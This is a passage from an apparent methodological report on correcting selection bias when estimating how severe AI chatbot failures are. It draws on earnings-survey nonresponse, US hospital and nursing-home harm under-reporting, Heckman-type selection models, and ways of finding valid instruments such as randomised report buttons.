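|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's method: fill each gap with the earnings of a similar person | 0.461 | 2.607 | 3.870 | 10.099 |
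| Answers only, weighted by characteristics | 0.464 | 2.641 | 3.869 | 10.227 |
| Answers only, corrected with a copula | 0.482 | 2.676 | 3.929 | 10.521 |
| Benchmark | 0.477 | 2.683 | 4.112 | 11.038 |

The copula closed about five-sixths of the gap that remained after weighting in the 90/50 ratio, which covers the upper half of the distribution, but only a quarter of the gap in the 50/10 ratio, which covers the lower half. The Gini coefficient went from too low to slightly too high. Bollinger and colleagues suspect that the remaining error at the bottom reflects differences between what low earners tell a survey and what official records contain. Their choice of a Frank copula may also contribute. With its single parameter, the response rate among similar workers can only rise steadily or fall steadily with rank, so the copula cannot reproduce a U-shaped pattern.

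This is encouraging for an analyst interested in high severities, but none of the three ratios goes beyond the 0.90 quantile, and the Gini coefficient is not designed to single out the top 1%. The test therefore gives good evidence that the method can correct a moderately high quantile, but little evidence about the 0.99 quantile, where men's refusals were most common.

### Harm in hospitals

Hospitals are closer to the AI case because their records also depend on someone noticing a harm and deciding to report it. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice compared hospitals' own records with harms that reviewers found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people.

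*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) asked hospitals whether their staff had reported 293 harms to patients discharged in October 2008. Staff had reported 40 of them, or an estimated 14%, including only 2 of the 18 most serious, which ended in death or permanent disability. Reporting rates did not differ significantly between harms that needed treatment but did no lasting damage and more serious ones, such as those that prolonged a hospital stay or killed the patient (p = 0.74).

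If reporting was unrelated to severity, then by the tail identity these systems recorded about the right share of severe harms while missing 86% of all harms. But 2 out of 18 is weak evidence. If we treat the 18 as a simple random sample, a 95% confidence interval for their reporting rate runs from about 1% to 35%. The recorded share of the most serious harms could therefore be anywhere from a tenth of the true share to two and a half times the true share.

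Reporting depended much more clearly on the type of harm. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms, such as infections. Administrators thought staff often didn't see a harm as reportable if nobody had made an obvious mistake, or if it was a known side effect. Some also worried that under-reporting would steer resources towards sudden, visible events like falls and away from slower ones like blood clots. Chatbot harms that build up over months may go unreported for similar reasons.

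A follow-up covered patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of the 266 harms the investigators had answers about, hospitals captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, with the other 16% unclear. That capture rate is higher than in 2008, but this time the investigators also counted other surveillance systems. Many hospitals applied narrow definitions of harm, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Once again, hospitals were no more likely to capture the more severe harms than the temporary ones.

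A broadly defined severe group can hide the absence of its worst cases. HHS OIG (2022) found that 74% of the more serious harms from the same month had prolonged a patient's care and only 10% had contributed to a death. Suppose hospitals captured none of the harms that contributed to a death and 35% of the others. The capture rate for the whole group would be 31.5% instead of 35%, a difference far too small to detect with 266 cases. A comparison of "severe" with "mild" failures can therefore show no difference even if the worst cases are all missing. An AI analyst who pools levels 4 and 5 to get a large enough sample runs the same risk.

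### Severe harms that providers had to report

Serious harm can go unrecorded even where reporting is compulsory. US nursing homes have to record residents' falls in regular assessments, which the government uses to calculate public quality scores. For *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), HHS OIG used hospital bills to identify major-injury falls that had put residents in hospital, then checked whether the nursing homes had recorded them. From July 2022 to June 2023, nursing homes left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls, as NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) reports, and the share left out ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. An earlier check of home health agencies, which HHS OIG (2026) cites for comparison, found that they had failed to report 55% of major-injury falls accurately.

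HHS OIG notes that providers may have a reason not to report events that lower their scores. That could explain the contrast with the hospital staff who reported every fall to an internal system, though the hospital sample was small and the two settings differ in other ways. AI companies face a similar conflict when a law requires them to report their own failures to a regulator.

An analyst cannot tell from the 43% figure alone whether severe falls are under-represented in the records. It implies a recording rate of 57% above the threshold, but the tail identity also requires the overall recording rate. Because most falls cause no major injury, the overall rate is close to the rate for minor falls. If nursing homes recorded 90% of minor falls, the share of major-injury falls in their records would be more than a third too low. If they recorded only 30%, that share would be nearly twice the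 true share, even though 43% of major-injury falls were missing.

Even after a provider captures a harm, it can go unreported to the government. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of the 94 harms captured by hospitals fell under federal or state reporting rules, and that hospitals had reported five of those 15. Anyone using the government's records would therefore have a less complete count than the hospitals did.

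### When the recorded tail is too heavy

Some records over-represent severe cases by design. Several hospitals in the follow-up required staff to disclose only harms that led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. If staff follow such a rule strictly, the record contains only severe harms, however rare they are.

The US patient-safety reporting programme PSRP is a less extreme case. It emphasises serious events, and 60% of its reports in 2017 described serious harm or death. Among the more serious hospital harms of October 2018, which exclude all temporary harms, only about 27% involved permanent harm, a life-saving intervention or death. Dividing 60% by 27% would not give the ratio of recording rates, because the programme also covers nursing homes and surgical centres and may define serious harm differently. But the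 difference is in the expected direction, and an analyst who took the programme's reports as typical of medical harm would greatly overestimate its severity.

The tail identity limits how large this error can be. No recording rate exceeds 100%, so the recorded share of severe cases can be at most the true share divided by the overall recording rate. The survey had earnings for about 80% of linked workers, so the share of top earners among those who answered could be at most about 1.25 times the true share. In the three-level example, only 6.57% of failures enter the record, so the limit is about 15 times the true share. If the provider recorded every failure at severity 100 and kept the other rates the same, the top level would make up 13% of the record instead of 1%, and the mean would rise from 3.7 to 16.2.

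Public AI databases record a tiny fraction of chatbot harms, so this limit hardly constrains them. Errors in the other direction have no such limit at any recording rate, because a database can always miss every severe case.

### Applying these findings to AI failures

The recording rates from earnings surveys and hospitals cannot be transferred to AI, and they do not transfer well even between groups of workers. An older study using a 1973 survey found that, among married men with non-working wives, higher earners were less likely to answer. Bollinger and colleagues found the same among married white men who were US citizens, although among all men higher earners were, on average, more likely to answer. Recording rates could differ just as much between two chatbots with different users, or between two topics within one chatbot.

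The method of checking transfers better. In each case, researchers found a second source that did not depend on the decision to report, and compared recording rates at different severities. A provider could do this by assessing a random sample of its log and seeing which failures were already in the record. The hospital investigators found 299 harms among 770 patients, but a provider would need a much larger sample. In the provider's example, 1 conversation in 100 is a failure and 1 in 5,000 is a severe one. Finding 299 failures would take about 30,000 conversations, and finding just 18 severe ones would take about 90,000.

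Even then, the second source would be weaker than a medical chart or an earnings record. A hospital chart usually shows what happened to the patient, at least until discharge, but a chatbot's log often stops before the harm occurs. Comparing recording rates by *apparent* severity would therefore miss some of the selection by actual severity.

The success of the copula correction is the hardest result to carry over to the chatbot provider. About 80% of linked workers had stated their earnings, so the method had to reconstruct only the other 20%. The provider has scores for 9% of its failures and would have to reconstruct the other 91%. The corrected tail would therefore depend far more on the choice of copula, and the provider would have no official record to check the result against.

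## Heckman's selection model and its test

The copula correction that Bollinger and colleagues tried on earnings generalises a model Heckman published in the 1970s. Heckman's model corrects only the average, but it includes a test for selection that standard statistical software runs in seconds. An analyst will probably try this test first, and could easily be too reassured if it finds no evidence of selection.

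### Two equations

The first equation describes the severity of every failure, recorded or not:

Y = X'β + ε

X contains the observed characteristics that affect severity, such as topic and language, and β contains their weights. The error ε is whatever makes a failure worse or milder than predicted from these characteristics. It has mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The second equation describes whether the failure enters the record:

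D = 1 if Z'γ + η ≥ 0, and D = 0 otherwise

Z contains everything in X and, ideally, an excluded variable such as the randomly enlarged report button. The error η stands for unobserved influences on recording, such as how readily a user complains. Recording depends only on the sign of the sum, so the model can fix the standard deviation of η at 1.

Heckman assumed that ε and η are independent of Z and *jointly normal*. Each then follows a bell curve, and a single correlation, ρ, describes the whole relationship between them. If ρ is zero, there is no selection. If ρ is negative, failures that are worse than their characteristics predict are less likely to enter the record. (Arellano and Bonhomme define the second error as resistance to being recorded, which reverses the sign of ρ.)

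Under these assumptions, the average severity of recorded failures is

E[Y | D = 1, Z] = X'β + ρσ · λ(Z'γ), where λ(u) = φ(u) / Φ(u)

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under it to the left of u. Their ratio λ is the *inverse Mills ratio*. Since Φ(Z'γ) is the propensity score, λ depends only on a case's chance of being recorded. λ is 0.35 when that chance is 80%, 2.06 when it is 5% and 2.42 when it is 2%, so the same correlation distorts a sparse record much more than a nearly complete one.

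Records of AI failures are usually sparse. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that users often give feedback on less than a few percent of interactions. Its basic correction weights each topic by its true share of interactions and assumes that, within a topic, feedback is unrelated to quality. Heckman's model replaces this assumption with joint normality.

### Two steps and a test

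Heckman's procedure treats selection as a missing variable in a regression. The analyst first fits a *probit*, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve, to predict D from Z. This step requires a log because it uses all failures, including unrecorded ones. It gives an estimate of λ for each failure. The analyst then regresses severity on X and the estimated λ, using only the recorded failures. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the test checks whether this estimate differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

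Analysts who do the steps by hand often get them wrong, so software matters. *Is the Magic Still There* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles from the journal *Criminology* that used the method. Fewer than a quarter fitted a probit in the first step, and only three clearly calculated λ. Many seem to have used the predicted probability instead. Ordinary standard errors are also wrong when selection is present, and Bushway and colleagues found them 10% to 30% too small.

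An analyst can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which is more precise if the assumptions hold. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) reports that in 1976 this cost $700 in computing time, compared with $15 for the two-step method. The cost is no longer a problem, but the calculation can still converge on the wrong answer. When Toomet and Henningsen refitted a textbook wage example from different starting values, they found a solution that fitted better than the published one.

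### An example with two groups

Suppose failures are equally severe in both halves of the report-button experiment, severity is measured in standard deviations, and ρ is −0.3. Users flag 5% of failures with the ordinary button and 15% with the larger one.

| | Ordinary button | Larger button |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures recorded | 5% | 15% |
| λ | 2.06 | 1.55 |
| Recorded mean minus true mean | −0.62 | −0.47 |

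The analyst doesn't know the true mean and so can't calculate either shortfall, but can see that recorded failures are about 0.15 more severe, on average, with the larger button. Because the buttons were assigned at random, this difference must come from selection or random variation. Dividing it by the difference in λ, −0.51, gives −0.3, the coefficient that the second step estimates. The analyst can then find the true mean by extending the line through the two groups to λ = 0, where every failure would be recorded.

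The test needs a fairly large record. If the provider's 10,000 failures were split evenly between the two buttons, the record would contain 250 failures from one button and 750 from the other. The difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect the selection only about 58% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,660 recorded failures.

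Correcting the mean is harder still, because the line must extend beyond the larger-button group by three times the distance between the two groups. An error of 0.05 in the measured difference therefore shifts the estimated true mean by about 0.15.

### Severe failures can be missing when the test finds nothing

The joint normality assumption implies a specific recording function:

r(y) = Φ( (Z'γ + ρ(y − X'β)/σ) / √(1 − ρ²) )

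In Heckman's model, among cases with the same characteristics, the probability that a failure is recorded must either rise with severity throughout or fall throughout. With a seemingly mild correlation of ρ = −0.3 and 5% of failures recorded, this probability falls from 4.2% at median severity to 0.7% at the 0.99 quantile. The worst 1% of failures then make up about 0.11% of the record, a ninth of their true share.

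That figure for the worst 1% comes almost entirely from the normal curve rather than the data. Under-representation of the worst 1% accounts for only about 4% of the 0.62 shortfall in the mean, so the two buttons could differ by the same amount even if the worst failures were recorded at the average rate. A significant coefficient is therefore evidence of selection somewhere in the distribution, but reading it as a measure of missing severe cases relies on the normal curve.

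A coefficient near zero is no more informative about the tail. The table compares four ways failures might enter the record, assuming severity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| How failures enter the record | Error in mean, 5% recorded | Error in mean, 15% recorded | Difference between groups | Worst 1% as a share of the 5% record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of severity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
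| Less often as severity rises (ρ = −0.3) | −0.62 | −0.47 | 0.15 | 0.11% |
| Most often at moderate severity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Equally often, except that the worst 1% never enter | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, users rarely report trivial failures or the gravest ones. The chance that a failure is recorded peaks at average severity and falls equally on both sides, so the errors cancel in the mean. Enlarging the button leaves the mean unchanged, and the coefficient on λ is zero. But the worst failures' share of the record is only a twentieth of their true share. Response rates in the earnings survey followed a similar pattern.

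Comparing quantiles can detect selection that comparing means misses. The third row is constructed so that recorded severities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.71 in the 5% group and 0.82 in the 15% group. The recorded 0.99 quantiles are then 1.64 and 1.90, against a true value of 2.33, so a comparison at that quantile could detect the selection. In the fourth row, a larger button brings in more failures but none of the worst 1%. The two records therefore have identical distributions, and comparing them cannot detect the selection at any quantile.

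### Without an excluded variable

The software will also run the test when Z and X contain the same variables. Only the curvature of λ then separates selection from the ordinary effects of X, and λ is nearly straight over most of its range, as Wojtyś and Marra (2015) note in *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection*.

Suppose the provider has no button experiment, and the chance of recording rises from 5% for short conversations to 9% for medium ones and 15% for long ones, which is an even spacing on the probit scale. With ρ = −0.3, the recorded means fall short of the true means by 0.619, 0.541 and 0.466 standard deviations. A straight line between the first and last would put the middle shortfall at 0.543. If severity can also vary linearly with length, the test can use only the middle group's difference from that line, which is about 0.001 standard deviations.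 Detecting that difference reliably would take several million recorded failures in each group.

Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*, which means that two variables move together so closely that a regression can't separate their effects. Two of the studies in the criminology review had correlations of at least 0.9 between λ and the severity of the crime. Only four of the 25 articles had an excluded variable that might have been valid.

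Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 cases with a true ρ of −0.7. With an excluded variable, they estimated −0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. Without one, they estimated −0.13, with a standard error of 0.73, so an analyst would have found no sign of strong selection. They then widened the range of their one characteristic until some cases were almost certain to be observed and others almost certain not to be. The estimate improved to −0.77, with a standard error of 0.09, still without an excluded variable. A chatbot provider whose recording rates stay between 5% and 15% has a much narrower range.

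Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. Where collinearity is a problem, he finds ordinary regression on the observed cases the most robust of the simple options. That is sensible advice for estimating the effect of a characteristic, but it doesn't help an analyst test for selection, because ordinary regression assumes there is none.

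### Replacing the excluded variable with curvature

*Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (Pan and Zhang, 2024) and *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable* (Kim and Lee, 2026) require neither joint normality nor an excluded variable. Both instead assume that severity depends linearly on characteristics while the chance of recording depends on them nonlinearly. They also assume that selection bias depends on characteristics only through that chance, the propensity score.

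Suppose users flag 5% of failures in conversations of 10 messages, 10% at 50 messages and 5% again at 90. The shortest and longest conversations have the same propensity score, so by assumption they have the same selection bias, and any difference in their recorded severity must come from length. If average recorded severity is 1.0 at 10 messages and 1.4 at 90, a straight line between them gives 1.2 at 50. A recorded average of 1.3 at 50 would be evidence of selection.

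The analyst would also see this if severity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Kim and Lee let the analyst add squared or cubed terms to the severity equation, as long as these do not absorb the curvature in recording that the method needs. But the analyst must still know which curves belong in which equation. Economists have long experience with the shape of wage equations, but nobody has comparable experience with AI harm.

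The assumption about the propensity score is also doubtful for chatbots. In the provider's example with selection, severity affected flagging in personal conversations but not in coding help. A coding failure and a personal failure could then have the same chance of being recorded but quite different selection bias. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their condition allows only restricted forms of such differences.

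The method works well when its conditions hold. In Kim and Lee's simulations of 5,000 cases, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Intervals from Heckman's model contained it 19% to 87% of the time, but Kim and Lee designed the simulations to break that model's assumptions.

On US wage data, Heckman's model and a regression that ignored selection both estimated the pay gap between Mexican-American and white men at 11.3%, and Heckman's test detected no selection. Kim and Lee's method estimated the gap at 8.9%. The true gap is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is better, but the difference shows how much the result can depend on the form of the recording equation.

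Even where this approach detects selection, it leaves the average severity of all failures unknown, because Kim and Lee cannot separate the intercept, which sets the overall level, from the selection bias. *Sample Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions* (Honoré and Hu, 2021) also does without an excluded variable. It does not use curvature in the recording equation instead, so it gives a range of possible values for a characteristic's effect instead of a single estimate.

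### Zeros, skewed costs and logarithms

Heckman's model fits harm data poorly even with a good excluded variable. If the analyst studies all conversations and gives harmless ones a severity of zero, 99% of the values are exactly zero, which a normal distribution cannot produce.

Economists sometimes handle zeros by redefining D. Toomet and Henningsen reproduce a study of medical spending in which D = 1 if a person spent anything, and Y is the logarithm of the amount. The researchers know that everyone else spent nothing, but an unflagged conversation in a chatbot's log may be harmless or an unreported failure. Setting D = 0 for both would mix the chance of harm with the chance of a report, so it is better to screen for likely failures first.

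Another common fix is to analyse log(Y + 1), which is defined at zero. But the result depends on the unit of measurement. A loss of $1,000 becomes 6.9 when measured in dollars and 0.69 when measured in thousands of dollars, while a loss of zero stays zero in either unit.

Costs are also heavily skewed, with many small losses and a few very large ones. Toomet and Henningsen simulated 1,000 cases with skewed errors in a related model with two outcomes. The model had a valid excluded variable, but the calculation often failed to converge. In the run they report, one intercept was estimated at −0.71 with a standard error of 0.04, although its true value was 0, so an analyst would have had a precise but badly wrong estimate of the average.

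Taking logarithms of losses reduces the skew, but the model then corrects the average logarithm instead of the average loss. If the logarithm of losses is normal, its mean corresponds to the median loss in dollars. With a median loss of $100, the mean loss is $739 if the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 2, and $2,276 if it is 2.5. A perfect correction to the average logarithm can therefore leave the total harm wrong by a factor of three. Joint normality also determines how much faster the tail of recorded losses thins than the true tail, which matters when estimating harms larger than any on record.

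Many AI failures have only a severity level from 1 to 5, but the second step of Heckman's method was designed for a continuous outcome. Bushway and colleagues warn that the two-step method has no simple equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, though criminologists have often used it for them. A *bivariate probit* suits such outcomes better. It fits two linked probits, one for whether a failure is severe and one for whether it enters the record.

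This brings the test closer to the upper tail, since the outcome can be "level 4 or 5". But the provider's record of 900 failures contains between 6 and 18 such cases, depending on how severities go missing, and the model still assumes joint normality. In practice, it also needs an excluded variable. When two criminologists used a bivariate probit to study police traffic stops, the model failed to converge because they did not have one.

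## Finding a variable that changes recording but not harm

The report-button experiment in the examples is idealised: the larger button brings in more reports and changes nothing else. Few variables in a real deployment are so clean. Before relying on one, an analyst should check four conditions:

- *Relevance*: the variable changes the chance that a failure enters the record.
- *Exclusion*: it has no other link to severity.
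- *Monotonicity*: it moves every failure's chance of being recorded in the same direction, or not at all.
- *Stable dependence*: it does not alter how severity and recording are related.

### What the data can and cannot confirm

Relevance is the easiest to check, since the analyst only has to compare recording rates. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of researchers that randomised gift-card lotteries, charity donations and reminders to apply Heckman's correction. The response rate was 1.9% with no incentive or reminder and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey with four randomised features, including an advance postcard and a shorter title, but together they had no detectable effect on response (p = 0.418), so the researchers did not use them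 to correct for selection. A provider that only changes the colour of a button may also find no effect on recording.

Exclusion is much harder to check. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) derives an inequality that must hold if a randomised variable has no effect on the outcome. For recorded failures and any range of severities A, it becomes

Pr(Y in A, D = 1 | ordinary button) + Pr(Y outside A, D = 1 | larger button) ≤ 1

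With recording rates of 5% and 15%, the left side cannot exceed 0.20, so the data alone cannot show that the button violates exclusion, however large the violation is.

Assuming monotonicity as well gives the analyst a useful check, which Huber and Mellace (2013), in *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models*, developed for wage data. If the larger button never discourages a report, every failure that enters the record with the ordinary button would also enter it with the larger one. If the button doesn't affect severity either, the failure would have the same severity in both cases. So for every range A,

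Pr(Y in A, D = 1 | ordinary button) ≤ Pr(Y in A, D = 1 | larger button)

When the provider splits its users at random into equal halves, the analyst can compare counts directly. Apart from chance, no severity level should have fewer recorded failures in the half with the larger button. But chance matters a lot at the highest severity levels. If the ordinary button yields 5 severe cases and the larger one yields 2, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur 23% of the time even if the two expected counts were equal. Counts of 50 and 20 would be clear evidence of a violation.

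Huber and Mellace tested two variables that economists often use to predict whether women have jobs. The first was the income of the rest of the family, mainly the husband's. This income may be linked to a woman's own earning potential, because productive people tend to marry each other, and tests on four data sets suggested that the assumptions were probably violated. The second was the number of young children, and tests on another four data sets found no violation.

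A variable can pass this check and still mislead the analyst. Suppose recording is unrelated to severity, but the larger button makes users warier, and severe failures fall from 100 to 50 among the 5,000 in that half. The record will contain about 5 severe cases out of 250 with the ordinary button and 7 or 8 out of 750 with the larger one. No severity level has fewer records with the larger button, so the variable passes. But the severe share has dropped from 2% to 1%, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that users over-report severe failures.

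Stable dependence is the least familiar condition. In *Quantile Selection Models with an Application to Understanding Changes in Wage Inequality*, Arellano and Bonhomme (2017) assume that a case's severity rank and its resistance to being recorded are *jointly* independent of the excluded variable, given the other characteristics. This is stronger than assuming that each is separately independent of it. A button under every reply might attract complaints about trivial mistakes, while a form headed "Report harm" might attract complaints about serious ones. Each could record 5% of the same failures, but the relationship between severity and recording would differ.

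This condition also has a testable consequence, which is that recorded severities depend on the excluded variable only through the propensity score. Two groups of similar users with the same recording rate should therefore have the same distribution of recorded severities, however the provider achieved that rate. A provider could test this by raising the rate to the same level with a prompt in one group and a larger button in another.

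A Norwegian survey shows why the test is worth running. *Selection in Surveys*, by Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, examines a survey about the early pandemic lockdown in which people were offered randomly chosen payments for taking part. The researchers could link the survey to government records on everyone invited. Payments and reminder emails both raised participation, but they changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Larger payments made the participants less representative, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study.

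The researchers attribute this to some people declining an invitation while others never see it. Several existing corrections gave ranges too wide to be useful or estimates far from the truth. A model that allowed for both kinds of non-participant came closer. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) applied a simpler model to the same survey, using only the reminders, and concluded that using payments as well may work better in some cases. Similarly, some chatbot users notice the report button and choose not to press it, while others never notice it.

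### Candidates in an AI deployment

Prompting randomly chosen users to report failures comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The coding tool Claude Code already asks users "How is Claude doing this session?", and a provider could ask a random half of its users a similar question. Anthropic says that when a user answers Claude Code's question, only the rating is recorded, so an analyst would need the conversation from another source, such as the log, to score its severity.

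The surveys that Anthropic lets organisations run among their own Claude users appear only at a natural break, never during a running task. This timing helps with exclusion, because a question asked after a task has finished can't change what happened during it. But a user who closes the window during a severe failure never sees the question. The analyst should therefore compare everyone in the half assigned to get the prompt with everyone in the other half. Comparing only the users who saw the prompt with those who didn't would violate exclusion, because how badly a session went affects who sees it.

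Repeatedly asking users about failures may also lead them to check the chatbot's answers more carefully, which would make later failures less severe. Using only each user's first session after the experiment begins avoids most of this problem.

The placement of a report button is easy to randomise, but users can see the button throughout the conversation, and a prominent one might remind them that the chatbot makes mistakes. Moving the button can also break monotonicity, because putting it in a sidebar might help people on computers but hide it from people on phones. Making the existing button larger carries less risk if it displays properly on every device.

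Reviewer workload affects recording because a busy team scores fewer of its cases. But a faulty model release can produce a surge of severe failures and a long queue in the same week, so workload fails the exclusion condition unless its cause is unrelated to the failures, such as a public holiday. Busy reviewers may also skip cases that look mild and keep scoring those that look severe, which would change the dependence between severity and recording even if the workload had an unrelated cause.

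Assigning cases to reviewers at random avoids the timing problem, since some reviewers get through more cases than others. Economists use judges in a similar way, and *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) points to a debate about whether monotonicity holds in those studies. A judge who is strict overall may be lenient about some offences, and a reviewer who scores most cases quickly may put off the distressing ones. Reviewers can also differ in the scores they give, which would make the measured severity depend on the reviewer even if the harm did not. The provider should therefore have a separate group rescore the cases without knowing who first reviewed them.

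A change in the share of traffic reviewed can be an excellent candidate, depending on how the provider chooses the additional conversations. If it draws them at random, the change amounts to a random audit. If it instead lowers the classifier score that triggers a review, every conversation that qualified before still qualifies and the classifier ranks conversations in the same order, so monotonicity and stable dependence both hold. Neither is guaranteed if the provider switches classifiers. The remaining danger is that the provider increased reviews because failures had become worse. It can avoid this by introducing the change for randomly chosen users first.

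The language of the reporting form clearly affects who can report, but comparing users who speak different languages is a poor way to use this. They may use the chatbot for different tasks, and the model may perform worse in some languages. They can also respond differently to the same request. *Digital Incentives in Surveys* (Cortes, Holzman and colleagues, 2026) found in a trial with parents that Spanish speakers took part in surveys more often than others but redeemed fewer of the gifts offered. A better design would offer a translated form to a random half of the users who speak one language. The English form should remain available to them, since removing it might discourage people who prefer to complain in English.

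The start date of a reporting duty may be a useful variable because the provider didn't choose it. China, for example, adopted a regulation in August 2023 that requires generative AI services to give users a channel for reporting problems, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. But if a new model version arrives in the same month, comparing failures before and after cannot separate the effect of the duty from the effect of the new version. It would help to compare the change with the change in a country that got the same version without the duty, as long as nothing else differed between the countries at the time.

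Many duties also fail the other conditions. A duty that applies only above a severity threshold raises recording only for severe cases, so by design it changes how recording depends on severity. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting voluntarily, so a duty could add some reports and suppress others. A duty may also bring in reports from people who see different harms. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers also identified some.

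### Shared causes, reactions and late harm

Corradi and Gutknecht assume in their quantile test that cases are independent, as is usual for such methods. One person's refusal to state their earnings tells us little about a stranger's earnings in another city. AI failures are less independent, because one defect in a model can harm thousands of users in much the same way.

Failures from the same defect tend to have similar severities, and how much this weakens the test depends on how the excluded variable varies. Suppose each defect produces 50 recorded failures whose severities have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. If the analyst compares two periods, each with its own defects, the variance of the average severity is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what it would be if the failures were independent. With 1,660 independent failures, the test would detect the selection in the Heckman example 80% of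 the time, but 1,660 failures correlated in this way provide only about as much information as 154 independent ones.

If the provider assigns buttons to users at random, each defect affects both halves, and most of its effect cancels out when the analyst compares them. This is a strong reason to randomise by user rather than rely on dates or model versions. The analyst should still calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole defects or whole users, because treating failures as independent could understate it. Identifying the defects takes judgement, since similar failures can have different causes.

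Users may also react to being monitored by becoming more careful or telling the chatbot less. If staff read a report and step in to help the user, the report reduces the harm, so prompting more reports will make failures milder. One remedy is to score only what happened before the report. The provider may also use reports to repair the model, in which case the two halves remain comparable only if the repair reaches both at the same time.

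The prompt could also change the model's behavior if its text entered the model's input or if the provider trained the model on the resulting ratings. To prevent this, the provider can keep the prompt out of the model's input and use the same model for both halves until the experiment ends.

Much of the harm happens after the conversation, often to people who never used the chatbot. For example, the victims of the $25.6 million AI-assisted scam that Wei and Heim mention would never see a report button.

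Late harm can also undermine exclusion. Suppose the provider sends half its users a reminder two weeks after a conversation. Some of them will by then have lost money on the chatbot's advice and will report it. The failures they report would look more severe than those other users reported immediately, only because more time had passed. The provider could avoid this by measuring severity equally long after the conversation in both halves, for instance by following up every reported case at one month.

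### A variable that changes harm but not recording

When severity largely determines whether a case is recorded, it may be hard to find a variable that changes recording but not harm. *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection* (D'Haultfoeuille, 2010) instead uses a variable W that changes the outcome but, once the outcome is known, has no further effect on whether it is recorded. One example is a survey that asks people whether they have taken drugs in the past month. Drug users may be reluctant to answer. Local drug prices affect how many people take drugs but are unlikely to affect a drug user's willingness to answer.

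For AI failures, the requirement is that

Pr(D = 1 | Y, X, W) = r(Y, X)

where X stands for characteristics such as topic and language, and the recording function may now depend on them as well as on severity. Give every recorded failure a weight of 1/r(Y, X), so that a failure with a 5% chance of being recorded counts as 20. Failures with a given severity and given characteristics then have an average weight of r × 1/r = 1, counting the unrecorded ones as zero. Since this holds at every severity, it also holds on average at every value of W:

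E[D / r(Y, X) | W, X] = 1

The analyst doesn't know r but can look for a function that makes this equation true for every value of W.

Suppose W is the financial stake of a task, and the provider had 10,000 failures in low-stakes tasks and 10,000 in high-stakes tasks. The analyst knows these totals and the recorded counts, but not how many failures were severe.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
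| All failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded mild failures | 891 | 810 |
| Recorded severe failures | 3 | 30 |

Let a be the weight for a mild failure and b the weight for a severe one. The weighted counts must add up to the totals:

891a + 3b = 10,000

810a + 30b = 10,000

The solution is a = 11.1 and b = 33.3, which means users reported 9% of mild failures and 3% of severe ones. There were therefore 100 severe failures in low-stakes tasks and 1,000 in high-stakes tasks. We can solve for a and b because the overall recording rate fell from 8.94% in low-stakes tasks to 8.40% in high-stakes tasks. If stakes affect recording only through severity, the higher share of severe failures must have caused that fall.

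W must take at least as many values as Y, and the severity distributions at those values must differ enough to give separate equations. A five-level severity scale therefore needs at least five bands of stakes. The analyst also needs the total number of failures in each band, including unrecorded ones. Public databases lack these totals, so a provider would have to estimate them by screening its log.

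Failures of every severity must also have some chance of being recorded. *Quantile Selection in the Gender Pay Gap* (Batbayar, Breunig and colleagues, 2025) requires r to stay above some fixed positive number. The method therefore fails when a reporting law has a minimum threshold, or when a harm leaves nobody able or willing to report it. A very small positive r also makes the estimate unstable. If one severe failure in 10,000 is recorded, each recorded case stands for 10,000 failures, so one case more or less changes the estimate greatly.

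### The method applied to German wages

Batbayar and colleagues applied this approach to 2017 German social security records for 119,930 women and 124,588 men. D was 1 for people in full-time work, who made up 42% of the women and 83% of the men. The outcome was the daily wage a person earned, or could have earned, in a full-time job.

Their W was each person's first recorded wage, from about age 22 on average, some 16 years earlier. Among full-time workers with similar characteristics, a 10% higher first wage was associated with a 2017 wage about 1.8% higher. The method assumes that, among people with the same potential wage and characteristics, the first wage does not help predict who works full time. The researchers chose the earliest wage because recent wages can affect unemployment benefits, which in turn can affect the decision to work. But the assumption is open to question, because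 a person who started on a high wage may also have more savings and feel freer to work part time.

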